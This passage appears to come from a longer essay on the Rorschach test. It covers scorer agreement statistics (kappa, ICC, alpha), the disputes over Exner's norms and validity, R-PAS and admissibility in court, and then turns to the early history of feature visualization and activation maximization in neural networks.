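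When a code is common, 90% agreement can be a good result. If, out of 100 responses, both scorers mark 45, neither marks another 45, and they split on 10 (5 each way), chance agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. Similarly, the students in the 2002 study agreed on 90% of responses about which part of the blot a person had used and on 89% about signs of disordered thinking, but kappa was 0.86 for the first and 0.58 for the second.

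Kappa for a rare code is also sensitive to single scores. In the first example, if one scorer had marked one more of the responses that the other marked, kappa would have been 0.48 instead of 0.39.

For totals, researchers usually prefer the intraclass correlation (ICC), because a scorer who counts seven movement responses is closer to one who counts eight than to one who counts two. In the version that Meyer and colleagues used,

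ICC = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*),

where *k* is the number of scorers per protocol. *B* measures how much the protocols differ from each other, and *W* measures how much scorers differ over the same protocol. In one of their samples, five clinicians scored each protocol. For FC, *B* was 11.23 and *W* was 0.38, which gives an ICC of 0.85. For FY, the code for shading that matters less than shape, *B* was 1.44 and *W* was 0.39, which gives 0.35. The clinicians disagreed by almost the same amount on both codes, but these patients hardly differed in FY. A reliability figure therefore describes a code as used on a particular group of people.

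Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*o / *D*e, where *D*o is the observed disagreement and *D*e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the judgments. In the first example, the scorers made 200 judgments, 18 of them "present" and 182 "absent". Two judgments drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 18 × 182 / (200 × 199), or about 0.165, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.165, again about 0.39. Alpha also works with any number of judges and with missing judgments, so it is useful when several people each label only some of the units in a network.

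### How reliability limits validity

In classical test theory, an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and random error. The reliability *r* is the share of the variation in *X* that comes from *T*. Random error makes *X* more spread out without bringing it any closer to a criterion *Y*, such as a diagnosis, so

correlation of *X* with *Y* = correlation of *T* with *Y* × √*r*.

Since no correlation can exceed 1, a score with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.80 with a perfectly measured criterion. Real criteria also contain errors, which lower the limit to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *The Interclinician Reliability of Rorschach Interpretation in Four Data Sets* (Meyer, Mihura and Smith, 2005) includes a summary of research on agreement in medicine and psychology, which gives a figure of 0.56 for psychiatric diagnoses from separate structured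 interviews. If the criterion had that reliability, the score could correlate with it at most √(0.64 × 0.56), or about 0.60.

The "true" score in this theory is only the consistent part of a score. If two scorers misunderstand a rule in the same way, their shared mistake counts as part of *T* and raises their agreement. Agreement between scorers also leaves out other sources of error, such as changes in a person's answers from one week to the next, so the real limit is usually lower. The formula fails if the psychiatrist who makes the diagnosis has seen the test score, because errors in the score can then affect the diagnosis.

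### The dispute over the published figures

Exner's manual reported percent agreement from two studies, with figures from 88% to 99% for the 32 scores it listed. Wood and colleagues objected that such figures could be high by chance alone. Their example was the code *m*, which scorers assign when a person sees a lifeless thing moving, such as a flag in the wind. About one response in 20 gets this code. Two scorers who assigned it at random to 5% of responses would agree 90.5% of the time. At that base rate, the manual's figures for *m*, 93% and 95%, correspond to kappas of only about 0.26 and 0.47.

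They also found that the manual had no reliability figures for several important indexes, including those for depression and suicide risk. Most of the figures it gave were for single responses, although clinicians mainly interpret totals. *A Comment on “The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach”*, a reply in the same journal, agreed that the system had received less careful scrutiny than one might have wished.

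This criticism showed that the manual had not established good agreement, but agreement could still have been good. In 1997 the psychologist Gregory Meyer combined the results of 16 studies published between 1992 and 1995. He sorted the codes into ten groups, such as location and content, and counted two scorers as agreeing only if they matched on every code in a group. Because most of the studies reported only percent agreement, he had to estimate the kappas. They ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 and averaged 0.86.

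Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal (1997), in *The Reliability of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, rejected both Meyer's reading of their criticisms and his statistics. In his rejoinder, *Thinking Clearly About Reliability* (1997), Meyer accused them of relying on a limited part of the literature. Meyer was right about his estimates of kappa, which were never off by more than 0.06 when he and his colleagues later calculated kappas directly from five sets of records.

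The critics had a better argument about the groups. Even when scorers must match on every code in a group, high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on a rare code. If a code belongs in 2% of responses and two scorers disagree on half of those, their agreement for the whole group falls by at most one percentage point.

In 2000, Marvin Acklin and colleagues published agreement figures for nearly 90 codes, from two small samples scored by students with some advanced training. The average kappas were 0.73 and 0.78, and the average ICCs for summary scores were 0.78 and 0.80. Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues highlighted the weaker codes in *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System* (2001). Vista, the code for shading that a person sees as depth, had a kappa of 0.55 in one sample. Diffuse shading had 0.70 in one sample and 0.59 in the other. Both codes belong to a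 group for which Meyer had reported 0.85. Between 9% and 25% of the scores were below 0.60.

The two sides also had different standards. Meyer and colleagues followed a convention in which values of 0.75 and above are excellent, 0.60 to 0.74 good, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, and anything lower poor. Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues compared the Rorschach with the subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scale for adults, none of which has a reliability below 0.90. The higher standard seems reasonable for a test that may influence a court's decision about child custody, but fewer Rorschach scores meet it.

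### Eight sets of protocols

The 2002 study, whose coauthors included Exner, was the most detailed answer to the critics. It compared scorers in four samples of patients' protocols and in a fifth that combined them. In three more datasets, a computer replaced the codes for 10%, 20% or 30% of the responses with wrong ones, and the team compared the altered records with the originals. The kappas below are averages over 108 codes, and the ICCs are medians for the summary scores that were common enough to give stable figures.

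| Sample | Protocols | Kappa, single responses | ICC, summary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Experienced researchers | 65 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 95 clinicians, five per protocol | 19 | not calculated | 0.97 |
| Hospital clinicians, then researchers | 69 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The four samples combined | 219 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10% of responses miscoded | 57 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 20% of responses miscoded | 57 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
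| 30% of responses miscoded | 57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can score the system reliably. But the damaged records make the word "excellent" less reassuring, because the median ICC was still 0.82 when three in ten responses were miscoded. Meyer and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that summary scores can withstand a lot of random error, but it also means that a high ICC doesn't guarantee careful scoring. The students' results fall between those for 20% and 30% miscoding. The test was also lenient, because it compared each damaged record with the undamaged original. Two scorers who each made that many mistakes would agree less.

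The averages conceal large differences between codes. These are kappas for single responses, with each code's frequency in the combined sample.

| Code | Share of responses | Students | Experienced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blot | 42% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 36% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Human movement | 19% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Blood | 2.7% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Reflection of an object with a definite shape | 1.9% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
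| Strained logic | 1.7% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Black, gray or white as a color, more important than shape | 1.7% | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Shading seen as depth, less important than shape | 1.6% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Shading seen as texture, more important than shape | 0.6% | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Scorers generally agreed less on rare codes. In a 1999 study by Grønnerød, which used a Norwegian system based on Klopfer's, the average kappa was 0.87 for four common codes and 0.41 for six rare ones. Rarity doesn't fully explain this, since the students had little trouble recognizing blood or a reflection. They did badly when they had to judge how much something had contributed to a response. They agreed well on whether color had played any part (0.89), but much less on whether it had mattered more than shape (0.62) or less (0.59). People who label units may similarly agree that a unit responds to texture but disagree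 about whether the texture is fur.

Meyer and colleagues argue that small studies make the scoring of rare codes look less reliable than it is. Researchers often considered 20 protocols enough for a reliability study, so the team drew 100 random sets of 20 from its 219. One score counted vague responses to the whole blot, which made up 2.5% of all responses. Its ICC was 0.92 in the full sample, but the average in the small sets was 0.83, the lowest was 0.44, and 45% of the sets gave a figure at least 0.10 too low. This is a fair reason to doubt a low ICC for any one rare code in a small study, but it does not explain all the weak results. A few codes had mediocre ICCs even in the full sample, including 0.69 for strained logic and 0.54 for responses in which shading was seen as texture and mattered more than shape.

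### Single responses and whole protocols

Agreement on single responses is a stricter test than agreement on totals, because disagreements can cancel out when scorers add up their codes. Meyer and colleagues describe a protocol of 20 responses in which color influenced six. Two scorers might each count three FC and three CF responses, so that their totals match, yet disagree about all six. For CF alone, they would agree only on the 14 responses without color, a rate of 0.70, while chance agreement would be 0.745. Kappa would be about −0.18, worse than chance.

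Adding up the codes raised agreement most among the less skilled scorers. For the same 108 codes, the students' average rose from a kappa of 0.69 for single responses to an ICC of 0.78 for totals, while the experienced researchers' average rose from 0.91 to 0.93. For unusual combinations of ideas, a sign of disordered thinking, the students' agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

Mistakes cancel out only if they go in different directions. One patient gave eight sexual responses, and for each one, one student added the code for part of a human body while the other added the code for anatomy. That one protocol reduced the ICC for anatomy in the student sample from 0.86 to 0.61.

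If a clinician will interpret only total scores, checking that scorers agree on the totals is enough. A researcher who names units one at a time needs the stricter test of agreement on each item, because there is no total in which mistakes could cancel out. Agreement on totals matters again if the researcher claims, for example, that a fifth of a layer's units respond to faces.

### Scoring in ordinary practice

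Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal distinguish a test's ideal reliability, which experts achieve under the best conditions, from its field reliability, which practitioners achieve in their normal work. They compare this to DNA testing, which was reliable in well-equipped scientific laboratories but could be unreliable in some commercial ones.

In 1988 Exner himself reported the results of scoring quizzes given to more than 300 people who had attended his training workshops. They made errors in about 15% of the codes for what had determined a response, and in about 27% of the special scores, which include the signs of disordered thinking. Exner called the results "disconcerting" and warned that interpretations based on such scoring would be misleading and sometimes "totally wrong". Later editions of his manual did not discuss the study.

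The 2002 study gives a better picture of how clinicians score. The 95 who each scored a protocol by mail had all attended Exner's workshops, but they were volunteers who knew they were in a study. The hospital sample is closer to ordinary practice, because clinicians at the Austen Riggs Center in Massachusetts had scored those 69 protocols for their own patients before two researchers rescored them. The median ICC was 0.95. However, the researchers worked at the same hospital, where colleagues may share habits that scorers elsewhere don't have. Meyer and colleagues warn that good scoring depends on the scorer's training and continued care.

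Ronald Ganellen, a defender of the Rorschach, argued that it was unfair to demand field studies of the test when nobody had demanded them of other common tests. Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues replied that researchers had repeatedly checked how accurately clinicians score the Wechsler tests. As late as 2005, McGrath, Pogge and colleagues wrote in *Field Reliability of Comprehensive System Scoring in an Adolescent Inpatient Sample* that little was known about the Rorschach's reliability in the field.

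Even the hospital sample tested agreement only on scoring, because both scorers worked from the same written record. Two examiners might get different answers from the same person, or write them down differently. The 1996 critique noted that nobody had studied how closely clinicians followed Exner's procedure or whether they could record every word. The difference can be large in psychiatric diagnosis, where agreement from a structured interview was 0.75 when both clinicians attended the same interview and 0.56 when they held separate ones, according to the summary by Meyer, Mihura and Smith. Similarly, when two people label the same page of top-activating examples, their agreement doesn't show whether another set of images would have led them to the same label.

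### Different clinicians, same scores

Two clinicians can code a protocol identically and still draw different conclusions from it. Meyer, Mihura and Smith tested this by giving clinicians the scored structural summaries of 55 psychiatric inpatients, without the patients' answers or any personal details. The clinicians rated each patient on 29 statements, such as "feels lonely" or "jumps to conclusions", using a five-point scale from much less to much more than average.

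The three authors rated all the patients first. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 for single statements and 0.88 for five broader scales that combined related statements. For eight practicing clinicians who did the same task, the averages were 0.68 and 0.82. These clinicians came from an e-mail list for people interested in the Rorschach and had been in practice for 15 years on average. Agreement varied greatly between statements. For "inflexible thinking", the correlation was only 0.16 among the authors and 0.36 among the clinicians.

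Agreement also varied between clinicians. On single statements, the average correlation was 0.83 among the three most consistent of the eight clinicians and 0.55 among the three least consistent. The two clinicians who agreed least with each other could not both be right, although an unusual reading might be more accurate than the common one.

A reviewer suspected that the authors had agreed only because they knew that all 55 people were patients. To check, the authors generated random ratings with the same average and spread as their own, and found correlations close to zero. This result was almost inevitable, since independent random numbers rarely correlate, but it does confirm that believing everyone to be ill cannot by itself produce a correlation across patients.

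Correlations also ignore whether one clinician consistently gives higher ratings than another. One author rated consistently lower than another, by more than a standard deviation for some statements, but this had no effect on the correlation between them. In an earlier round with 17 clinicians, each had rated only 10 or 11 patients, so differences in how they used the scale lowered the correlations, which averaged 0.50 for single statements. Meyer, Mihura and Smith treat this as a flaw in the design, and show that mixing up the eight clinicians' ratings in the same way reduced their average correlation from 0.68 to 0.55. But these differences might matter to patients, because a patient normally gets a report from one clinician, who may tend to rate high or low.

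The clinicians had learned the same system, and the authors had chosen statements that its scores supposedly measure, so much of the agreement may come from applying the same published rules. Clinicians who know those rules would presumably also agree about a structural summary that a computer had filled with invented numbers. The study shows that Exner's system had made interpretation far more uniform than one would expect from the freehand readings of Klopfer's time.

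## Norms, validity and the second scoring reform, 1999 to 2026

Exner's rules treated seeing a reflection in an inkblot as a sign that a person overvalued themselves. Scorers rarely disagree about whether someone has seen a reflection. In Exner's norms, only 7% of adults gave a reflection response, but other researchers found that 29% of ordinary adults did. A clinician who followed the rules would therefore describe nearly a third of ordinary people as narcissistic, even if scorers coded every response correctly.

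### Ordinary adults who looked disturbed

Until 1999 even the Rorschach's critics mostly trusted its norms. Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues recall that the psychologist Irving Weiner called them a "pillar" of the test's scientific status in 1998. *Current nonpatient data for the Rorschach, WAIS-R, and MMPI-2* (Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian, 1999) reported results from 123 adult volunteers in central California who were not psychiatric patients. They took the Rorschach, an intelligence test and the MMPI-2, a revision of the MMPI questionnaire. Their average scores on the other two tests were normal, but on the Rorschach about one in six reached the pathological range of Exner's schizophrenia index, compared with fewer than 1% of his own sample.

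The table shows three other signs. Its last two columns come from newer samples. The first covers 450 Americans from a group that Exner began testing in 1999. The second is an average for 17 countries, calculated from 4,704 protocols and reported in *Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer, 2007).

| Sign | Exner's original sample | California | Exner's new sample | 17 countries |
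|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of responses fit the blot badly | 3% | 48% | 10% | 41% |
| Depression index in the pathological range | 5% | 15% | 14% | 31% |
| Affective Ratio below 0.40 (few responses to the last three cards) | 3% | 33% | 9% | 27% |

In 2001 James Wood and three colleagues gathered 32 studies of the test in American adults who were not patients. They compared 14 scores with Exner's norms, and the adults looked more disturbed than the norms on every one. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the gap was at least half a standard deviation for nine scores, and the largest was 1.67 standard deviations.

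Viglione and Meyer fairly object that 22 of the 32 samples had no procedure for excluding patients or disturbed people, that half consisted of students or the elderly, and that participants in one had to keep still with electrodes on their heads. But the pattern appeared among students, veterans, police officers and psychotherapists, and these groups are unlikely to all have trouble perceiving reality. Viglione and Meyer also found the results hard to dismiss completely.

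Wrong norms can lead to wrong diagnoses. Exner had reported that 90% of 320 patients with schizophrenia exceeded the 20% mark for badly fitting responses. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have schizophrenia, and 90 of those 100 exceed the mark. If 3% of the other 900 also exceed it, as in Exner's original sample, the clinic wrongly flags 27 people, and about three in four of those flagged are ill. If the true rate among the 900 is 41%, the clinic wrongly flags 369 people, and about one in five of those flagged is ill.

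The norms also distorted research on validity, because some researchers used them in place of a control group. Gacono and Meloy compared prisoners who had antisocial personality disorder with Exner's tables and concluded that the prisoners were narcissistic, anxious and prone to distorted perception, but ordinary Americans differ from the tables in the same ways. A 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by Hiller and colleagues included four studies of Exner's system that used his norms for comparison. Their average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.27 in the seven studies that didn't use the norms. The gap narrows when larger studies are given more weight, with averages of 0.34 and 0.24.

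### Four explanations for the gap

In *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*, Meyer (2001) considered four explanations. People's mental health might have changed, Exner might have tested a different kind of person, the scoring rules might have changed, or examiners might have given the test differently.

The first explanation doesn't work for reflections. Exner himself had found them in the protocols of 35% of a small group of college students in 1969, and he later reported rates of 30% for clergy and 24% for surgeons.

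The case for the second is stronger. Exner recruited largely through workplaces, unions and social organizations, and Viglione and Meyer suggest that this may have attracted unusually well-adjusted people. To see how unusual they were, Meyer compared Exner's norms with 2,125 protocols from nine samples in different countries. On the median score, people in these samples looked 0.38 standard deviations less healthy than Exner's volunteers, and about as healthy as outpatients Exner had tested at the start of therapy. Meyer considered the overall differences from the norms relatively small. But if ordinary adults score like people who are starting therapy, a clinician can't use most of these scores to tell the two groups apart.

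Exner's manual lists which objects fit the shape of each blot, and most of the revisions after 1974 moved answers toward the "poor fit" category. Clinicians were therefore probably scoring new patients by stricter rules than those used to set the norms.

Viglione and Meyer also describe an experiment on differences between laboratories. They and three colleagues took 40 protocols from Exner's new sample and 40 from the California sample, and graduate students in a third laboratory rescored all 80. The students did not know where the protocols came from, how anyone had scored them before, or what the study was for. The two samples had differed by more than 0.4 standard deviations on 36 of 129 scores under the original scoring, but differed that much on only three after rescoring.

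Most of the large differences between these two groups had therefore come from the scorers. The third laboratory's results usually fell between the other two, although its figures for how well responses fit the blot were closer to California's, which were less favorable. The median ICC between laboratories was 0.72, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 in three datasets from scorers who worked or trained together. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that each laboratory had developed its own way of settling unclear cases. An interpretability team could develop similar habits when labeling units, and agreement among its members would not reveal them.

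Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer recommended their international averages for interpreting adults' scores. They advised against drawing many conclusions about mental illness in children, because results from 31 samples of children and adolescents varied too much. Their figures for adults removed several false alarms. For example, Exner's manual had taught that a protocol without any texture responses (such as "a furry rug") was a sign that someone was guarded with other people. Only 11% of his sample gave none, but the international average was 57%.

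### Which scores measured what they were supposed to measure

A clinician with accurate norms knows how unusual a score is, but may still be wrong about what it measures. In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether the 65 main scores in Exner's system measure what they are meant to. They ran separate meta-analyses of the published, peer-reviewed studies of each score, and distinguished external criteria, such as psychiatric diagnoses and observers' ratings, from self-reports.

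The average correlation was 0.27 with external criteria and 0.08 with self-reports. To illustrate, suppose half the people in a group have a certain problem and half score high on the sign meant to detect it. With a correlation of 0.27, about 64% of the high scorers and 36% of the low scorers have the problem. With a correlation of 0.08, the figures are 54% and 46%.

Defenders explain the lower figure by saying that the Rorschach records how people behave during a task, while a questionnaire records how they see themselves. This is plausible for traits people don't notice in themselves. But if the explanation is accepted, disagreement with a questionnaire can never count against the Rorschach, so the external criteria matter more.

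| Support from external criteria | Scores |
|---|---|
| Excellent (correlation of at least 0.33) | 13 |
| Good (at least 0.21) | 17 |
| Modest | 10 |
| Little or none | 13 |
| No relevant studies | 12 |

The scores with the strongest support mostly concerned perception and thinking. One is the Perceptual-Thinking Index, which combines responses that fit the blot poorly with signs of disordered thought. Another counts responses in which a person relates several parts of a blot to each other. The scores with the weakest support were mostly very rare codes or more recent scales, including the Isolation Index and the Egocentricity Index. Clinicians had interpreted responses to the white spaces as a sign of contrariness, but that interpretation also lacked good evidence.

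### The critics' second look

In *A Second Look at the Validity of Widely Used Rorschach Indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues accepted the evidence for 13 cognitive scores, which concern how many responses people give, how they combine parts of the blots, how well their responses fit the blots, and how oddly they speak or reason. Garb had called in 1999 for a moratorium on using the Rorschach in clinics and courts, and they now withdrew that call as it applied to these scores. They still preferred an ordinary intelligence test for measuring cognitive ability.

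They then examined the four other scores with the highest correlations in the 2013 review. This time they included unpublished doctoral dissertations, because researchers are often less likely to publish weak results.

| Score | Supposed meaning | 2013 review | Critics' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide Constellation | Risk of suicide | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Weighted Sum of Color | Influence of emotion on thought | 0.38 | 0.41 |
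| Sum of Shading | Distress | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Anatomy and X-ray | Preoccupation with the body | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Wood and colleagues added 16 studies of anatomy responses, in which the average correlation was only 0.04. They also attribute the fall in the correlation for shading to missing dissertations, but that explains only part of it. The correlation had already dropped from 0.41 to 0.22 when they replaced some of the comparison groups in the published studies with the international norms.

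The high figure for the Suicide Constellation comes from just three studies. One, with 90 patients, found no correlation. Another found a correlation of 0.54, but its researchers had chosen the components of the index because they worked in that same group, so the result was almost bound to look good. The third tested the finished index on 104 new patients and found 0.51. Wood and colleagues think this result deserves further research, but that it is too early to use the index in decisions about patients. The second study shows why people who label units need to test their labels on held-out examples, because a label will nearly always fit the images that suggested it.

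Weighted Sum of Color correlates with several diagnoses but may not measure the influence of emotion. In four studies, patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions, scored higher than other patients. But their average of 3.52 was close to the international average of 3.11 for ordinary adults, while the comparison groups scored unusually low. In a dissertation with 50 adults, the score had almost no correlation (−0.08) with friends' and relatives' ratings of the trait it supposedly measures. A study that small could miss a modest correlation, but the score may be another real pattern attributed to the wrong cause, like the eyes in the images of unit 143.

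Mihura's team replied in the same journal that the critics had made errors in their data, missed relevant studies and reported no reliability figures for their coding. Even if some of those complaints are right, an estimate that depends so heavily on the choice of studies and comparison groups is a poor basis for telling someone they are in distress.

The two sides also described their agreement differently. Wood and colleagues called the 2013 estimates an "unbiased and trustworthy summary of the published literature", but argued that the published literature was biased. A later defense of the test quoted this phrase without the word "published".

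### What R-PAS dropped, kept and changed

Meyer, Viglione, Mihura and two colleagues had meanwhile developed a successor to Exner's system, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS), which they published in 2011. They chose its scores mainly on the evidence from their meta-analyses, which were still unpublished.

*An Inter-Rater Reliability Study for the Rorschach Performance Assessment System* (Viglione, Blume-Marcovici and colleagues, 2012) lists the other considerations, which included simplicity and the opinions of experienced clinicians. The developers also asked whether a response resembled the trait it was supposed to reveal. Seeing "a violent person", for example, clearly expresses an aggressive idea, but using the white space has no such connection to anger.

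R-PAS dropped the Egocentricity Index and the Isolation Index, among others. It kept most of Exner's codes for individual responses and added some scores from other researchers, including measures of dependency and aggressive content. The results come on two pages, with the better-supported scores on the first.

The developers also changed how examiners give the test. People who give more responses have more chances to earn almost every code, so differences in talkativeness can look like differences in personality. An R-PAS examiner asks for "two, or maybe three" responses per card, encourages anyone who stops at one, and takes the card back after four. In the international samples under Exner's rules, people gave an average of 22 responses, with a standard deviation of 7.9. *An Interrater Reliability Study of Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R–PAS)* (2017), an Italian study by Pignolo,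 Giromini and colleagues, found an average of 25.5 and a standard deviation of 4.2. The reduction in spread is large, though the people in the two datasets also differed in other ways.

R-PAS also has new international norms, and clinicians can adjust many scores for complexity, meaning how productive, detailed and integrated a person's responses are overall. For instance, four responses with human movement is about average, but it is high for someone whose other responses are simple and low for someone whose other responses are elaborate.

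The developers kept some doubtful scores. R-PAS still includes anatomy responses, whose validity the critics estimated at 0.07 four years later. It also includes Vista, the code for shading seen as depth, on which scorers had already agreed poorly under Exner's system.

### Agreement under R-PAS

Three studies tested whether scorers agree when they use the new system.

| Study | Protocols | Scorers | Mean ICC | Weakest codes |
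|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viglione and colleagues | 50, patients and others | Two students from one laboratory | 0.88 | Vista 0.44, vague responses 0.54 |
| Kivisalu and colleagues (2016) | 50, not patients | The original examiner and a blind scorer | 0.78 | Mildly deviant responses 0.30, Vista 0.32, peculiar logic 0.39 |
| Pignolo and colleagues | 112, patients and others | Pairs from a group of five | 0.78 | Color without any shape 0.41 |

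The first result is probably too favorable for ordinary practice, because one of the system's developers had trained both students and, in some cases, one of the students had access to the original scoring. Kivisalu's team used a harder test, comparing individual responses instead of totals. Percent agreement in that study was at least 82.7% for every code, including the three with an ICC under 0.40. None of the Italian scorers had yet reached official proficiency in R-PAS, so 0.78 may be a reasonable estimate for people who are still learning.

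Pignolo and colleagues also calculated agreement after adjusting for complexity. The two scorers of a protocol agreed almost perfectly on its complexity (0.94), which raises their agreement on any score that increases with complexity. The adjustment reduced the average ICC only from 0.78 to 0.74, but it reduced the ICC for one score, which combines human movement and color, by 0.27. Two labelers of a unit could similarly show higher agreement if they both notice that its images are busy and colorful, even when they disagree about what the images have in common.

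In all three studies, the scorers worked from the same record of a person's answers. A French team led by Serge Sultan used Exner's system to test the same people twice, three months apart, with a different trained examiner the second time. Viglione and Meyer report that the median correlation between the two occasions was 0.53 for a core set of 47 scores. Scorers can therefore agree about a record that the same person would not produce again a few months later.

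### The dispute over use in court

Journal editors invited both supporters and critics of the Rorschach to review together whether courts should accept it as evidence. In *Legal Admissibility of the Rorschach and R-PAS*, Viglione, de Ruiter and colleagues (2022) concluded that courts would probably admit R-PAS results if a competent evaluator used well-chosen scores to assess relevant psychological processes. They rejected other uses, such as psychological profiling. They also found that lawyers do not challenge the Rorschach unusually often, but this is weak evidence of its quality because few lawyers are likely to know the research on individual scores.

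Areh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They proposed that tests used in court should have scorer agreement of at least 0.80, preferably above 0.90, and a validity coefficient well above 0.60. They drew on a 2018 case at the European Court of Justice, in which a psychologist had used the Rorschach to assess an asylum seeker's sexual orientation. The court held that authorities could accept such a report only if its methods were sufficiently reliable by international scientific standards. Both sides agree that this use of the test was improper.

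R-PAS meets the lower of the two proposed standards for scorer agreement, since Schneider and colleagues (2020) found an average ICC of 0.89 across four studies. It would fail the proposed standard for validity, but defenders replied that nearly every psychological test would fail it too. In research for the manual of a leading intelligence test, people with mild Alzheimer's disease scored about 19 points below average, a difference equivalent to a correlation of 0.54. The proposed rule would therefore exclude the test as evidence of their impairment.

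The defenders are right that 0.60 is an unrealistic threshold. But a judge has to decide about one person, and a correlation of 0.27 leaves much room for error in any one case, even if it is typical for psychology. The average also includes scores with almost no validity, so a court needs to know which scores an expert relied on.

### One index, three checks

The history of the Egocentricity Index shows why psychologists needed all these checks. Exner's coding rules let scorers count reflections consistently, which mattered because reflections have triple weight in the index. Newer norms then showed that reflections are common among ordinary adults, so clinicians had less reason to be alarmed by one. But consistent scoring and accurate norms could not establish that the index measured self-focus. When researchers compared it with external evidence, they found little support for it, and R-PAS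 left it out.

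## How researchers came to read pictures of neurons, 2009 to 2020

In 2009, four computer scientists in Montreal described a way to generate an image that most activates a chosen unit in a neural network. Later researchers made these images much clearer, partly by building in their own assumptions about what natural images look like. By 2020, a group at OpenAI was using these images as evidence in what it hoped would become a natural science of neural networks, and critics were warning that the field relied on untested intuitions.

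### From random noise to a picture

The method borrows from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. They had to guess which images to try. With an artificial network, a researcher can calculate how every pixel affects a unit and let a computer build the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, call this activation maximization. It works as follows:

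1. The computer fills an image with random pixel values.
2. It runs the image through the trained network and records the unit's activation.
3. It calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise as each pixel became brighter.
4. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the activation stops rising much, or for a fixed number of rounds.

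If *a*(*x*) is the activation for an image *x*, and *ε* is a small step size, each round replaces *x* with

*x* + *ε* × (gradient of *a* at *x*).

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust its weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Suppose a toy unit receives just two pixels, *p* and *q*, and its activation is 3*p* − 2*q*. The gradient is (3, −2). If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. One step with *ε* = 0.1 moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.3, and the activation rises to 1.8. Further steps would raise it without limit, so the method needs some restriction on the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, fixed the image's overall size. Their objective was to

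maximize *a*(*x*) subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*,

where ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They set *ρ* to the average for the images in their dataset and rescaled the picture after every step.

### The first pictures and their labels

Erhan's team applied the method to small networks, some trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. They described some of the third-layer pictures from the digit networks as "pseudo-digits". They concluded that some units in one of the networks trained on photographs detected corners.

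The team started from nine different random images for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. They also fed each unit's picture to the other units in the layer, and the picture mostly excited the unit it came from. These are good reasons to think the pictures showed something specific about each unit, but neither check tested the labels. To test "corner", the team could have drawn corners, crosses and curves and compared the unit's activations.

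Human judgment also affected the method. Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two other ways of picturing a unit. They had no objective measure for choosing among the three, but thought activation maximization produced sharper and more interesting results. They also tried keeping the pixel values within the range found in real digits, but gave this up because the pictures came out worse. On larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same picture. They suspected that the method had worked because their images were so simple.

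### Why the raw pictures look like static

On large image classifiers, the basic procedure usually produces images that people can't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture made to activate the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, colorful noise.

An image optimized to activate a unit can look like static, partly because many tiny changes add up. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a barely visible change to any one of them shifts the unit's activation by 0.01, and the effects add, random changes would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the activation by about 4 in total. The gradient shows which direction to change each number to raise the activation, so changes of the same size together raise it by about 1,505. The objective doesn't favor images whose neighboring pixels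 match, so the result looks like static rather than a smooth picture.

The design of these networks probably contributes too. Many layers process the image through a small window that moves several pixels at a time. If a window three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the others fall inside one. The gradient is then stronger at alternate pixels, which produces a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation, but says that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

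Researchers generally treat the static as a nuisance to remove. An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that nobody has conclusively shown that natural images lack such fine patterns. If the patterns are present, a network may use them, and a cleaned-up picture would then leave out part of what the unit responds to.

### What each remedy adds

To get recognizable pictures, researchers add a regularizer, *R*(*x*), which is larger for images that look less natural. The objective becomes

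maximize *a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*),

and each round now replaces *x* with

*x* + *ε*₁ × (gradient of *a*) − *ε*₂ × (gradient of *R*).

The two step sizes set how much weight the unit and the regularizer each get. Some remedies alter the picture directly between steps instead of using a formula for *R*.

| Remedy | What the computer does | Assumption about natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, or blurs the picture at every step | They are mostly smooth |
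| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates and resizes the picture slightly before every step | Small movements don't change their content |
| Patch statistics | Makes the colors in small patches more like those in real photographs | They contain typical combinations of colors |
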